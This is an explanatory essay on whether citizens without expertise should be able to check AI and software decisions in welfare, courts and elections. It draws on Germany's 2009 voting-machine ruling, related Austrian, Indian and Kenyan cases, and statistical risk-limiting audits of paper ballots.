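# Should high-stakes public decisions by AI be checkable by ordinary citizens?

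## Which public decisions AI now makes or shapes, and what it means to check one

Governments use software to calculate taxes and pensions, select benefit claims for fraud investigation, match faces against police records and count votes. More and more of this software is artificial intelligence (AI), which now mostly means programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following instructions a person wrote. Most legal systems let people dispute official decisions about them, but grounds for a dispute are hard to find when nobody can follow how the decision was made. In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without expert knowledge. This principle can be called public examinability. Whether it can and should bind AI in administration, courts and elections is an open question.

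Danish law ties full welfare entitlement to having worked 225 hours in the previous year, and a private consultancy built a tool to apply this rule automatically. According to *The algorithmic administration*, an explainer by the Berlin advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, a software error cut many recipients' payments, and municipalities then had to recheck every case by hand, which took thirty minutes to three hours per case.

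A recipient could probably have checked whether her cut was right if someone had told her which hours the tool counted. She had her payslips, the threshold was in the law, and the rest was addition. Her caseworker could have checked it with the file. A programmer with the source code could have found the bug but, without the payslips, could not have said whether it had affected her.

A French welfare recipient had much less information with which to check a decision. Soizic Pénicaud, a digital rights researcher who trained people working with welfare claimants, heard from one caseworker whose only advice to people in trouble with the system was that "it's the algorithm's fault". Pénicaud and several civil society groups filed freedom of information requests and obtained the details of the algorithm in November 2023. According to AlgorithmWatch, statistical analysis then showed that the system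 treated disabled people, single mothers and poorer people in general as potential fraud risks, which in many cases led to an automatic suspension of benefits. The system covered 13 million households, none of which could have discovered this pattern from its own letter.

Both cases concern a high-stakes public decision, meaning a decision by or for a public body that affects someone's liberty, income, legal status or vote, or affects who governs. A lay check is a test that a person without technical training can use to find out whether a decision is correct. Such a check was possible in the Danish case but not in the French one.

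### Software that decides and software that advises

Since 2017, Germany's federal Administrative Procedures Act has let an authority issue a decision with no human involvement, but only where a specific legal provision allows it and the law leaves the authority no discretion. In *Germany* (2026), a survey of the country's law on automated administration, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that authorities have barely used fully automated systems so far. Advisory software, which prepares a decision or offers a forecast or recommendation, has spread to many fields and faces few legal barriers. Humans therefore still formally make nearly all decisions, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer see a risk that officials will stop using the discretion the law gives them and accept the software's recommendations uncritically, a tendency known as automation bias.

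In a case about Schufa, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, the European Court of Justice held that the score itself is an automated decision if a bank's refusal of credit depends heavily on it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer relay an objection to this ruling. The old test was whether a human took part, which is easy to establish, but the new one is how much the human influenced the decision, which the person who was turned down may have no way to show.

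American policy has the same difficulty. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an April memo from the White House budget office, calls AI "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), issued in August by the government's personnel office, applies that wording to recruitment. Its test is "functional, not formal": an official who reads the applicant's documents and reaches an independent view has made the decision, but one who merely ratifies the software's output has not, even if the paperwork says otherwise.

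That definition seems right, but the agency itself writes the record that is supposed to show which of the two happened. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told the trade publication FedScoop that a principal basis "can be really hard to tell". She prefers to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Her question is more useful to anyone trying to check a decision, because a recommendation that officials nearly always follow needs as much checking as a decision does.

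### Written rules, learned models and three kinds of opacity

A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote, such as an income threshold or the Danish limit on hours. A machine-learned model uses a rule that a program derived from past cases by searching for the combination of features that best predicts, say, fraud. That rule may consist of thousands or billions of numerical weights that no one can restate as a sentence. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are machine-learned models that produce text. An office might use one to summarise a file or draft a letter, and a second run on the same file may produce a differently worded summary.

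The difference matters in practice when something looks wrong. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank Brookings, contrasts a database query, whose logic an administrator can trace step by step, with an AI system's suggestion that an agency deny someone a benefit, which may be hard to explain or even reproduce. This contrast doesn't hold for every system, because a machine-learned model can be a short table of points that anyone could add up, and hand-written code can go wrong without anyone noticing, as the Danish recipients found.

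What keeps outsiders from following a system is therefore only partly a matter of how it came to be. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, drew the distinction that much later writing relies on, between three forms of opacity:

- secrecy, where a company or a state deliberately withholds how the system works;
- technical illiteracy, where the information is available but most people cannot read code or statistics;
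- the opacity of machine learning itself, which comes from the way the algorithms work and the scale at which they have to run to be useful.

Each form calls for a different remedy. The French requests for information addressed secrecy but not illiteracy, so people who knew statistics had to turn the disclosed details into a finding. If a model is large enough, even statisticians can measure what it does across many cases without being able to explain what it did in one. Transparency, meaning the disclosure of information about a system such as its code, data or purpose, remedies only secrecy, and the disclosed information may not enable anyone to check a decision.

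An outsider may also be unable to tell who answers for the decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) distinguishes "decisional" scrutability (whether outsiders can understand the reasons and evidence behind a decision) from "responsibility" scrutability (whether they can identify the official or institution behind it). The French caseworker's reply failed on both counts, because she gave no reason for the outcome and blamed something that cannot be held to account.

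### How much of this there is

The United States publishes an unusually detailed count of federal AI uses because agencies must list them every year. According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the 2025 inventory, last updated in April 2026, contains 3,611 uses, and agencies class 445 of them as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445, including a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for its call centres. Brookings found that 17 uses at the Social Security Administration support service delivery and benefits processing.

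These figures are less reliable than they look. GovExec puts growth over the previous year at 105 percent and Brookings at 69 percent, because they start from different totals for 2024. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's reporting had changed and its actual use had not changed much. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the uses with a reported status were still pilots or had not started.

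The count also leaves a lot out. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, so an office chatbot with ten thousand users need not be listed separately. OMB's 2025 memo excludes software whose behaviour follows only "human-defined rules", so a similar American tool to the Danish one would probably be missing. Agencies also placed 110 uses in a category for AI that the memo presumes to be high-impact but that they judged not to be. The Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that they often did so on the ground that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

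"High-impact" is a poor stand-in for "high-stakes". It includes uses that don't involve decisions about anyone, such as safety functions in infrastructure, and misses rule-based systems that determine people's income. The inventory does show that even basic disclosure is far from complete. Agencies must describe the testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals behind each high-impact use, but Brookings found some of the required information missing for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed.

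Examples outside the United States are scattered. One that affects legal status comes from Germany, where the migration office uses dialect-recognition software to help establish where asylum seekers come from. AlgorithmWatch reports that scientists regard the method as pseudoscience.

In criminal justice, AI is often used before a case reaches a judge. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the FBI lists nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition, and a face match can determine whom the police investigate first. OMB's memo also presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for decisions on bail, sentencing or parole. However, the inventory covers only executive agencies, so it omits the risk scores that many American state courts consult when making those decisions.

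In elections, AI is used mostly for tasks around the vote count. Some American election offices, for instance, use software to compare signatures on postal ballots, and a false mismatch can mean that someone's vote isn't counted. In *When Robots Start Running the Show*, Lenz and Gramatikov describe an app that would weigh every candidate against a voter's values and recommend how to vote, and they report that entrepreneurs are already working on versions of it. Such an app might sway an election, but no public body decides anything through it, so the questions it raises are not about whether a public decision can be checked.

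The best-known case of AI in government is Albania's Diella, which has so far made no publicly known decisions. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the state's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet and promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible". Firstpost reported that the power to award public contracts would move step by step from the ministries to Diella. By February 2026 it was technically still a chatbot, and an Albanian IT expert told Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) reports that prosecutors accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks.

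Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the presidential decrees that concern Diella. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its final decision on 9 November, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The grounds were largely jurisdictional. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that the lawmakers lacked standing and that the provisions had no constitutional effect of their own for the court to review. The judges added that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. In Caputo's terms, that is a ruling about responsibility, and it leaves open whether a losing bidder could ever find out if Diella had assessed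 the bids correctly.

The bidder may have to wait until the system is in use before asking about a decision. In October the economy minister was still promising that AI would enter procurement that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026). In mid-November Rama said that the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. In his speech, published in Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said Diella would assemble each firm's file from more than 40 public registers and oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, while people would still make the decisions. That would make Diella advisory software, and as with other such software, it would be uncertain who really decides. Rama also promised "absolute transparency", and a losing bidder would want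 to know what that includes.

### Who checks, and what they check

Whether a decision is checkable depends on who is checking it. The person affected knows the facts of the case but seldom understands the system. Any citizen can take an interest without having a stake, but usually cannot see the case file. Experts have the skill to check the system and may get access, but everyone else must then take their word, as they do with an expert audit.

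It also matters what they check. They might look at the rule, at its application to the case or at the result. Applied to the Danish benefit, the two questions give nine different checks:

| | The person affected | Any citizen | An expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Does my letter state the threshold that the law sets? | Does the published rule match the law? | Does the code do what the agency says it does? |
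| Its application | Did the tool count my hours correctly? | Normally closed, because the file is private | Does a rerun on the same data give the same answer? |
| The result | Do my own payslips lead to the same payment? | Do the published totals look plausible? | Do the payments hold up across thousands of cases? |

Checking the application means following the steps the software took, while checking the result means working out whether the answer is right without relying on those steps. The Danish municipalities checked results when they went through the cases by hand. Pénicaud and her allies examined a rule and learned a great deal about the system, but not whether the agency had been right to suspend any particular household.

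Results are much harder to check when software predicts instead of calculating. No document, such as a payslip, can show whether a fraud-risk score is right. If an agency flags a household and finds no fraud, the score may still have been a fair estimate of the odds. If the agency never investigates households with low scores, nobody learns what fraud the model missed. An expert can test the score over many cases, but a person who gets a letter saying they were flagged can at most confirm that the facts in it are true and argue about whether those facts should count.

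Agencies offer several things in place of a lay check that are easy to confuse with one. An explanation is an account of why a decision came out as it did, usually given by the body that made it. Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. In its memo, OMB asks for some of this, including a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but someone may have a right of appeal and still be unable to tell whether an appeal is worth making. A certificate is information published with a result that lets others confirm it without repeating or understanding the work that produced it, just as anyone can check a completed sudoku.

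Public examinability belongs in the middle column of the table. It requires that any citizen be able to check a decision, whereas most appeal systems serve only the person affected. Votes are suited to public checking because ballots carry no names. Benefit decisions are harder to open to the public because the files identify claimants, and a stranger checking every step would have to see the claimant's wages.

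## The 2009 German ruling that citizens must be able to check an election without expertise

The principle of public examinability comes from a dispute over voting machines. At the 2005 election to the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, roughly two million people in five states voted on computers from the Dutch company Nedap. The machines were used in 39 of the 299 constituencies, according to *Zur Verfassungsmäßigkeit des Einsatzes von Wahlcomputern* (Karpen, 2009), a Hamburg law professor's commentary written before the court ruled.

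The judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) describes how the machines worked. A voter pressed keys under a sheet that looked like the paper ballot and read the choice back on a small display. The machine stored the vote only on a removable memory module. After the polls closed, it added up the votes and printed the totals. The volunteers running the polling station had a control unit that counted how many people had voted, so they could confirm that the machine held the same number of votes. But nobody in the room could tell whether it had stored a vote for one party as a vote for another.

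### Official approval and the case against it

Voters had to rely on official approval instead. The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, Germany's national institute for measurement standards, tested a sample of each type of machine. The Interior Ministry then approved the type and authorised its use in the election. The manufacturer declared that the machines it delivered were identical to the sample. When members of the public asked for the test reports and the documents Nedap had submitted, the ministry refused, citing company secrets.

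Two voters objected. The Brad Blog's *German High Court* identifies them as the political scientist Joachim Wiesner and his son Ulrich, a physicist. They first complained to the Bundestag, which rules on objections to its own election. It rejected their complaint in December 2006, and they then took it to the Constitutional Court.

One of their arguments concerned checksums, which are short strings of characters calculated from a program that normally change if someone alters the program. A Nedap machine could display its checksums so that officials could compare them with the manufacturer's papers. But the machine's own software calculated them, so a manipulated program could have displayed the expected characters.

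The Chaos Computer Club (CCC), an association of German hackers, gave the court evidence from a 2006 test of a Dutch Nedap voting computer, which the testers considered only slightly different from the German models. The CCC had worked on the test with a Dutch campaign called "We do not trust voting computers". The testers reported that a person with brief training could swap a storage chip in under five minutes, and an experienced person in about one. Manipulated software could reassign votes to another party before storing them. It could also give a party a preset share of the vote without being detected in a trial run.

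The ministry replied that an attacker would also have to get past each local authority's storage arrangements for the machines, and that people can manipulate paper and postal votes too with enough effort. Nobody had evidence of tampering in 2005.

The court didn't settle this argument, leaving open whether the machines met the technical guidelines and whether officials had supervised them adequately. *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*, a case study from the National Democratic Institute, separates the complaint's two claims, that using the machines was unconstitutional and that somebody could hack them, and reports that the court upheld the first. The ruling would therefore apply equally to a Nedap machine that had never miscounted a vote.

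### From three constitutional principles to a rule about machines

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, expressly requires elections to be general, direct, free, equal and secret, but it does not expressly require them to be public. The Federal Constitutional Court gave three grounds for inferring that requirement from the article on elections together with the article that makes Germany a democracy and says all state authority comes from the people.

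The first is democracy. In a representative system, officials and laws ultimately get their authority from the election of parliament, so a defect in the election undermines that authority. The judges accepted that the legislature and the executive have a duty to run elections properly, but held that this duty cannot by itself give a parliament legitimacy. Voters must be able to convince themselves that the transfer of power was lawful, which requires a procedure that lets people detect and correct manipulation and refute unjustified suspicions.

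The second ground is that Germany is a republic, in which elections are the common business of all citizens. The judges concluded from this that monitoring elections is also the citizens' task, and that every citizen must be able to understand and verify the central steps without technical knowledge. This part of the reasoning takes only three sentences, but most of what is distinctive in the ruling depends on it. Checks by experts chosen by rival parties might satisfy the democratic ground on its own, but if checking is every citizen's task, it can't require expertise in computer science.

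The third ground, the rule of law, is more general. Officials, including those who run elections, must exercise state power in public so that people can see what they do and hold them to the law.

Throughout the ruling, the court refers to the citizen's "well-founded trust" in the election. Such trust requires good grounds, which an opinion poll on trust would not measure. Most people who used the Nedap machines may have been happy with them, but they had no grounds of their own for believing the count. Giving citizens those grounds also helps an honest government, because it can then answer a losing party's accusations with evidence that citizens can check for themselves.

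The requirement covers only the "essential steps" of an election, above all casting and counting the votes. The judges mentioned, for example, that a district returning officer may do preparatory work in private before a committee establishes the result in public. Marking the ballot is exempt because the vote is secret. The legislature also has wide latitude in deciding how to make the essential steps checkable.

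The court then explained why computers need special precautions. The judges called fraud in a paper election "virtually impossible" under German rules, before adding that it at least takes a lot of work and carries a high risk of discovery. A person who alters a voting machine can affect every vote cast on it, and a fault in one program can affect every machine that runs it. The judges cited no evidence that paper fraud is virtually impossible, and the claim seems to overstate how secure paper is. Their argument depends only on the weaker claim that a single act can do much more damage to a computerised count.

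From all this they derived a fairly concrete test. Voters must be able to verify for themselves, without knowing much about computers, that the machine has recorded their vote truthfully, either for the count itself or at least for a later recount. Officials and interested citizens need an equally effective check. Several features of the Nedap system failed:

- The display could not prove what had gone into the memory, because the voter still had to trust the machine that produced the message.
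- The printed totals showed how many votes the machine had processed, but not whether it had assigned them to the right parties.
- Reading out the memory a second time only repeated the count of the same electronic record, which nobody had been able to check in the first place.

Under the test, a citizen needs a record that doesn't depend on the software and that she can compare with the software's result, but she doesn't need to understand the software itself. With paper ballots, she only needs to be able to read and count.

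### What the court refused to accept instead

The government's main defence was that officials had checked the machines on the public's behalf. The Federal Constitutional Court held that neither testing a sample nor inspecting the actual machines before polling day makes up for citizens' inability to check. It said the same about a broad set of other measures, including secure storage, comparison with the approved sample, criminal penalties for fraud and the local organisation of the count. These measures may well make fraud harder, but they don't let voters find out whether it happened.

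More surprisingly, the court was almost as dismissive of openness. The complainants had argued that the test reports and source code should be public, and the Bundestag had replied that Nedap's trade secrets outweighed the public's interest. The judges didn't decide who was right, because they thought publication would contribute little to the control the constitution requires. Only interested specialists can evaluate such technical documents, which concern a stage long before the vote. Even a voter who understood every line of the approved program would not know whether it was running in her polling station on election day. Letting the public take part in the approval procedure had the same weaknesses.

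So transparency and expert audit can support a lay check but can't replace one. The CCC had also cast doubt on technical remedies, telling the court that stronger security measures make a system more complex and leave even fewer people able to examine it.

The court described voting systems it would accept. In one, the machine stores the vote electronically and prints it on paper. The voter checks the paper before casting the vote, and officials collect the paper for later checks. In another, the voter marks a paper ballot with a digital pen that records the choice at the same time. In a third, a scanner reads the paper ballot after the voter marks it. The judges left open whether other techniques could meet the standard, so they did not rule out cryptographic voting.

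The Interior Ministry had objected that a paper record can't remove distrust of a voting machine if the machine itself prints the record. That seems wrong as long as voters read the record, because each voter knows how she voted and can see whether the paper matches her vote. The objection is stronger if most people never look.

### The exceptions, and why the election stood

The legislature may restrict public examinability to a limited extent if another constitutional interest justifies it. The Federal Constitutional Court gave postal voting as an example. Nobody can observe how a ballot gets filled in at a kitchen table, but postal voting lets more people take part, and the constitution requires that elections be open to all. The advantages claimed for voting machines did not justify an exception:

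- **Fewer mistakes.** Machines can prevent accidentally spoiled ballots and counting errors, which helps to give every vote equal weight. The judges did not decide how much this matters, because a machine that also keeps an independent record offers the same benefit.
- **Secrecy.** The Bundestag had argued that a secret vote and a public election pull in opposite directions. The court found no such conflict, since voters can check how the machine recorded their own vote without anyone else learning what it was.
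- **Speed.** The constitution does not require a result shortly after the polls close, and German officials usually had a provisional one within hours using paper.

Unlike the other cases, postal voting can't provide its benefit without the restriction, because people can't vote at home and in public view at once. A voting machine can be accurate and still leave a paper record, so a gain in accuracy doesn't excuse the loss of a check if a different design could provide both.

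The complainants won on the principle but didn't get the new vote they wanted. The judges ruled that the voting machine ordinance and the use of these machines in 2005 were unconstitutional, but weighed the violation against the interest in keeping a parliament that voters had elected in good faith. There was no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or that anyone had manipulated one, so the possible effect on the distribution of seats was marginal at most. The breach was also unintentional, and the law had been unclear at the time.

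The first of these reasons is uncomfortable because one complainant had argued that he couldn't be expected to prove manipulation when the machines made that impossible. Karpen had also warned against putting the burden of proof on voters. The court in effect accepted that nobody could check the 2005 count, then relied on the absence of evidence against it. This is defensible as a decision about remedies, since unseating elected members over an unproven error would also do serious harm. But it means the right to check protected only future voters. A week after the ruling, the European digital rights group EDRi reported in *No e-voting in Germany* (2009) that the machines would not be used in that September's election and that the earlier results remained valid.

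### Austria: a lay check by the election commission

Two years later Austria's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof (2011), adopted much of the German wording in a case with a weaker constitutional basis. In May 2009 the national student union had let students vote over the internet for the first time. About 2,000 out of more than 230,000 did so, according to WU Vienna's *E-Voting Pilot in Austria Cancelled by Constitutional Court*. Several student groups challenged the result and cited the German judgment.

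The Austrian judges replied that the German case had concerned a national parliament, and they found no constitutional principle of public elections that covered a student union. However, the act governing student elections required that the election commission be able to carry out all its duties in an electronic vote, including establishing the result. The court therefore concluded that the commission itself must be able to check the essential steps reliably, without special knowledge or the help of experts. The ministry's regulation didn't specify how the commission could find out whether the system had worked correctly, so the court struck down the rules on electronic voting.

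The German standard therefore requires that citizens in general be able to check an election, while the Austrian one requires this of the members of a commission. The Austrian court seemed ready to accept somewhat less for individual voters. It criticised the regulation for not even providing for a transparent examination of the technology and software, with results the interested public could see. That sounds more like an expert audit with published findings than a check voters could do themselves.

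The regulation included several of the substitutes that the German court rejected. An accredited body had to certify the software, and members and observers of the election commissions could inspect the source code. One student group told the court that nobody could assess the code in the nine hours available. The judges held that expert certification cannot replace the state's own guarantee, through the election commissions, that an election follows the rules.

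Accounts of what remained to be checked also seem to conflict. The science minister told the court that the voting data were on a CD-ROM and could be printed out at any time. According to WU Vienna, the head of the commission had deleted all the data a month after the election, worried that someone might misuse them. In any case, the judges did not think a summary printed from a CD-ROM was enough.

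As in Germany, the complainants won but did not get a new election. The Verfassungsgerichtshof's press release, *E-Voting als gesetzwidrig aufgehoben* (2011), explains that the court upheld their complaints but that the law does not allow a student election to be repeated after a certain time.

### India: a paper record that officials mostly don't count

India's Supreme Court reached a different conclusion about a much larger voting system. In *Association for Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India*, the petitioners asked for a return to paper ballots. Failing that, they wanted voters to put the machine's printed slip into a ballot box themselves, or officials to count every slip. A two-judge bench rejected all three requests in April 2024 (Khanna 2024, leading opinion), during a general election with about 970 million registered voters.

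Unlike the Nedap machines, the Indian ones already print a paper record of each vote. After the voter presses a button, a slip with the candidate's name, number and symbol appears behind a window for seven seconds, then drops into a sealed compartment. India's Supreme Court called such a paper trail indispensable in 2013. After each election, officials count the slips from five randomly chosen polling stations in each assembly constituency, or in each assembly segment of a parliamentary constituency, and compare them with the electronic totals.

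Khanna accepts that voters have a fundamental right to have their votes accurately recorded and counted. But he separates this right from the means of protecting it, and holds that it doesn't include a right to a count of every slip. He argues that a full count would delay results and require twice as many staff, and that people who count by hand make mistakes and sometimes cheat. He also relies on past checks in which, by the Election Commission's figures, officials compared more than 40 million slips with the electronic counts and found one mismatch. It arose because a presiding officer had forgotten to delete the votes from a test run.

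This is better evidence than the German government had, because it comes from actual comparisons with paper. It also shows that a partial check can be very useful. How much assurance a sample gives depends on its size and the margin of victory, and the judgment contains no calculation based on either.

The two courts also disagree about suspicion. The German judges found a violation without any sign of tampering, because citizens had no way to look for it. Khanna warned that persistent doubts without evidence can themselves create distrust and discourage people from voting. Dipankar Datta, the other Indian judge, thought mere suspicion was not enough even to bring such a case. Both courts wanted to protect public confidence, but the German judges thought the ability to check an election justified that confidence, while the Indian judges were more worried that repeated demands for checks would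 damage it.

Datta also responded to an argument that "a European nation", presumably Germany, had given up electronic voting after a court ruling. He answered that even West Bengal is more densely populated than most European countries, and that the petitioners had not shown that the two countries' machines were alike. The second answer is stronger, because the German ruling concerned machines with no paper record and so gives little reason to reject machines that have one.

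The court nevertheless ordered another safeguard. Candidates who finish second or third may request a check of the microcontrollers in 5 percent of the machines in each constituency or segment. The manufacturers' engineers do the check, and the candidate pays for it unless they find tampering. Candidates may attend, but most could only watch. Under the German standard, this would be an expert audit, carried out by employees of a company with an interest in the audit's outcome.

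It is hard to say whether the Indian system as a whole would satisfy the German court. Voters can check the slip without expertise, which meets the first half of the test. The second half requires that citizens can reliably check the result, but the judges didn't say how many of the paper slips someone has to count.

### Kenya: verifiable, but by whom?

Article 86 of Kenya's constitution requires the electoral commission to ensure that any voting method is "simple, accurate, verifiable, secure, accountable and transparent". Presiding officers must count the votes and announce the results promptly at each polling station, and returning officers must collate those results openly and accurately. Because results are announced locally, an ordinary citizen can compare the figure she heard at her polling station with the one that later appears in the total.

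The article doesn't specify who must be able to verify the system or what expertise they may need. One lawyer could argue that an audit by independent specialists makes a system verifiable. Another could reply that the word "simple" suggests a check by ordinary voters, but a system can be simple to use without being simple to check. Khanna calls India's machines "simple, secure and user-friendly", and pressing a key on a Nedap machine was easy too. The German formula avoids this ambiguity because it requires that citizens be able to check an election without expertise.

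### Whether the German standard is a ban in practice

Many people read the German ruling as the end of electronic voting. The CCC's *Federal Constitutional Court Stops Electronic Voting Roulette* (2009) announced that the use of voting computers was unconstitutional, and EDRi's headline was just as categorical. If that reading is right, critics can fairly say that the court set a condition no computer can meet and presented it as a design rule.

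The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the section of the electoral act that permits voting machines, and it described designs that would be constitutional. According to The Brad Blog, the judge Andreas Voßkuhle said that the decision did not rule out digital voting for good. The office of the Bundeswahlleiterin, the official responsible for federal elections, likewise describes the judgment as setting rules for the use of voting machines. Manuel Kripp similarly argued that the 2011 ruling in Austria set out the conditions under which online voting could be constitutional.

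The practical objection, that checkable machines lose much of their advantage, is harder to answer. Local authorities bought the machines to get results sooner, save money and need fewer volunteers, but they gain much less if they must also print, store and sometimes count paper. Karpen reports that Hamburg decided against even digital pens, a design the court would later approve of, for its 2008 state election because it feared manipulation. Germany still votes on paper in federal elections. The standard may therefore amount to a ban in practice, although machines that aren't worth buying once voters can check them were perhaps not very good value before.

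For internet voting, the standard comes closer to a ban. A voter at home has no sealed box of paper records to rely on, so she would need another check that she can carry out and understand without expertise. The court didn't say this is impossible, but it gave no example of such a check.

The Bundestag had raised a broader objection in 2006. It argued that as technology advances, people may presume that a system works if specialists have examined it in a special procedure before its use. Most people do presume this about lifts and aircraft. The court answered that citizens hand power to the state through an election, so the state's own assurance that the election was conducted properly is not enough. That is a strong reason to treat elections differently, but it leaves open whether the same demand can apply to decisions the state makes once it has that power.

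## How a vote count can be checked without trusting the machine

Three years before the German ruling, Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of the American standards institute NIST proposed a similar requirement for voting machines in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (2006). They call a system software-independent if an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. The software may contain undiscovered errors, but any error that changes the result must leave evidence that people can find without examining the software.

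The Nedap machines fail this test because their software kept the only record of the votes. A machine passes if it also prints each vote for the voter to check. Rivest and Wack call the system strongly software-independent if officials may legally use the paper to correct the result without a new election.

They give up on trusted software mainly because nobody can find every error in a large program at a reasonable cost. They also doubt that testing machines on election day can make up for this. Tests can miss many problems, and when a machine fails one, officials still don't know whether the real result is wrong. They cite a machine that held only 3,000 votes when officials expected it to hold 10,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and part of the election had to be rerun. A day of test votes would probably not have exposed the limit.

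America's voluntary federal guidelines for voting systems have included software independence since February 2021. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) found gaps in the original definition when they tried to state it mathematically in *A Declaration of Software Independence*. Read literally, the definition accepts a system that raises an alarm after every election, because it doesn't penalize false alarms. It also doesn't specify what counts as "detectable", and a fault may be detectable only with an instrument that no election office can afford.

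Their version therefore defines software independence relative to a list of available audits. In the weak form, if an altered version of the software can give a result that the correct software could not have given, at least one of its runs must fail the audit. This still allows fraud that usually escapes detection. In the stronger form, every run that gives such a result must fail.

Public examinability demands more than either form because it also specifies who must be able to do the audit. If only a forensic laboratory could find a system's faults, the system might still be software-independent, but it would not satisfy the German court.

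### Paper ballots and the hand recount

The easiest way to get software independence is for voters to mark paper ballots by hand and for officials to count them with a scanner and keep them for a recount. Some American polling places instead use ballot-marking devices, which print a ballot from the choices a voter makes on a touchscreen. Either way, people can later count the paper ballots without knowing anything about the machines.

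However, *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) points out that a paper-based system can't produce convincing evidence unless the paper trail is complete and intact. If someone swaps a ballot box overnight, an honest recount can confirm the wrong winner. Jamroga and colleagues describe a check for this. Before opening a box, officials compare its seal with a photograph taken at the polling place. If the seal has been disturbed, they interview everyone who had custody of the box, look for forged ballots and compare the number of ballots with the number of signatures in the poll book. An observer needs access and patience to follow these steps, but no technical training.

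Printed ballots are a problem for blind voters, who may need software to read their ballots back to them. Rivest and Wack accept that a system can be software-independent for most voters but not for blind voters.

Counting every ballot by hand also takes time and staff, which is partly why India's Supreme Court refused to order it. Statisticians have worked out how many of the paper ballots people need to check.

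### A risk-limiting audit, ballot by ballot

In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by eye until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never gets strong enough, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit is the largest possible chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong result. Colorado introduced such audits statewide in 2017.

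The method that Stark (2022), in *ALPHA*, calls the simplest and most widely tried is BRAVO, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*, introduced. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, set out its steps. Suppose that a scanner reports 60 percent for one candidate and 40 percent for the other, and that the risk limit is 5 percent:

1. The score starts at 1.
2. Officials draw a ballot at random and read it.
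3. If it is for the reported winner, they multiply the score by 1.2, which is twice the winner's reported share of 0.6. If it is for the loser, they multiply by 0.8, which is twice 0.4.
4. They repeat this until the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 0.05. At any point they may give up and count all the ballots.

Two ballots for the winner followed by one for the loser would take the score to 1.2, then 1.44, then back to about 1.15. The shortest possible audit would take 17 ballots, all for the winner.

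The threshold of 20 comes from treating the score as a gambler's purse. The gambler starts with one dollar and, before each ballot is drawn, bets a fifth of the purse that it will be for the reported winner. If the election was really a tie, each bet is equally likely to multiply the purse by 1.2 or by 0.8. These average to 1, so the game is fair, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty in a fair game is at most one in twenty. If the reported winner actually lost, the odds are against the gambler and the chance is even smaller. A wrong result therefore passes the check at most 5 percent of the time.

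If the reported result is right, the odds favour the gambler and the purse tends to grow. Ten ballots will contain, on average, six for the winner and four for the loser, which multiplies the score by 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22. Fifteen such groups of ten bring it to about 20.5, so the audit needs around 150 ballots. With logarithms, the average gain per ballot is

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201

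and the score has to gain ln 20 ≈ 3.00 in total, which takes about 149 ballots. The formula that Blom and colleagues give includes a small correction, because the last ballot usually carries the score a little past the threshold. It comes to 153.

Individual audits vary a lot around this average. A sample that splits 90 to 60 ends the audit, but one that splits 88 to 62 gives a score of only about 9, so officials have to keep drawing ballots. According to *rlacalc*, an online calculator for these audits, about a quarter of audits with this margin would end within about 60 ballots, one in ten would need more than 300, and one in a hundred would need more than 600.

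The size of the electorate hardly matters, but the margin matters a great deal. *DiffSum* (2015) gives a shortcut for BRAVO's average sample, 2 × ln(1/risk limit) divided by the square of the margin. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the work:

| Reported result | Margin | Ballots needed on average, at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 20 points | 150 |
| 55–45 | 10 points | 600 |
| 52.5–47.5 | 5 points | 2,400 |
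| 50.5–49.5 | 1 point | 60,000 |

Most large elections are not that close. Lindeman and colleagues calculated the expected sample size for 255 state-level presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, and the median was 307 ballots.

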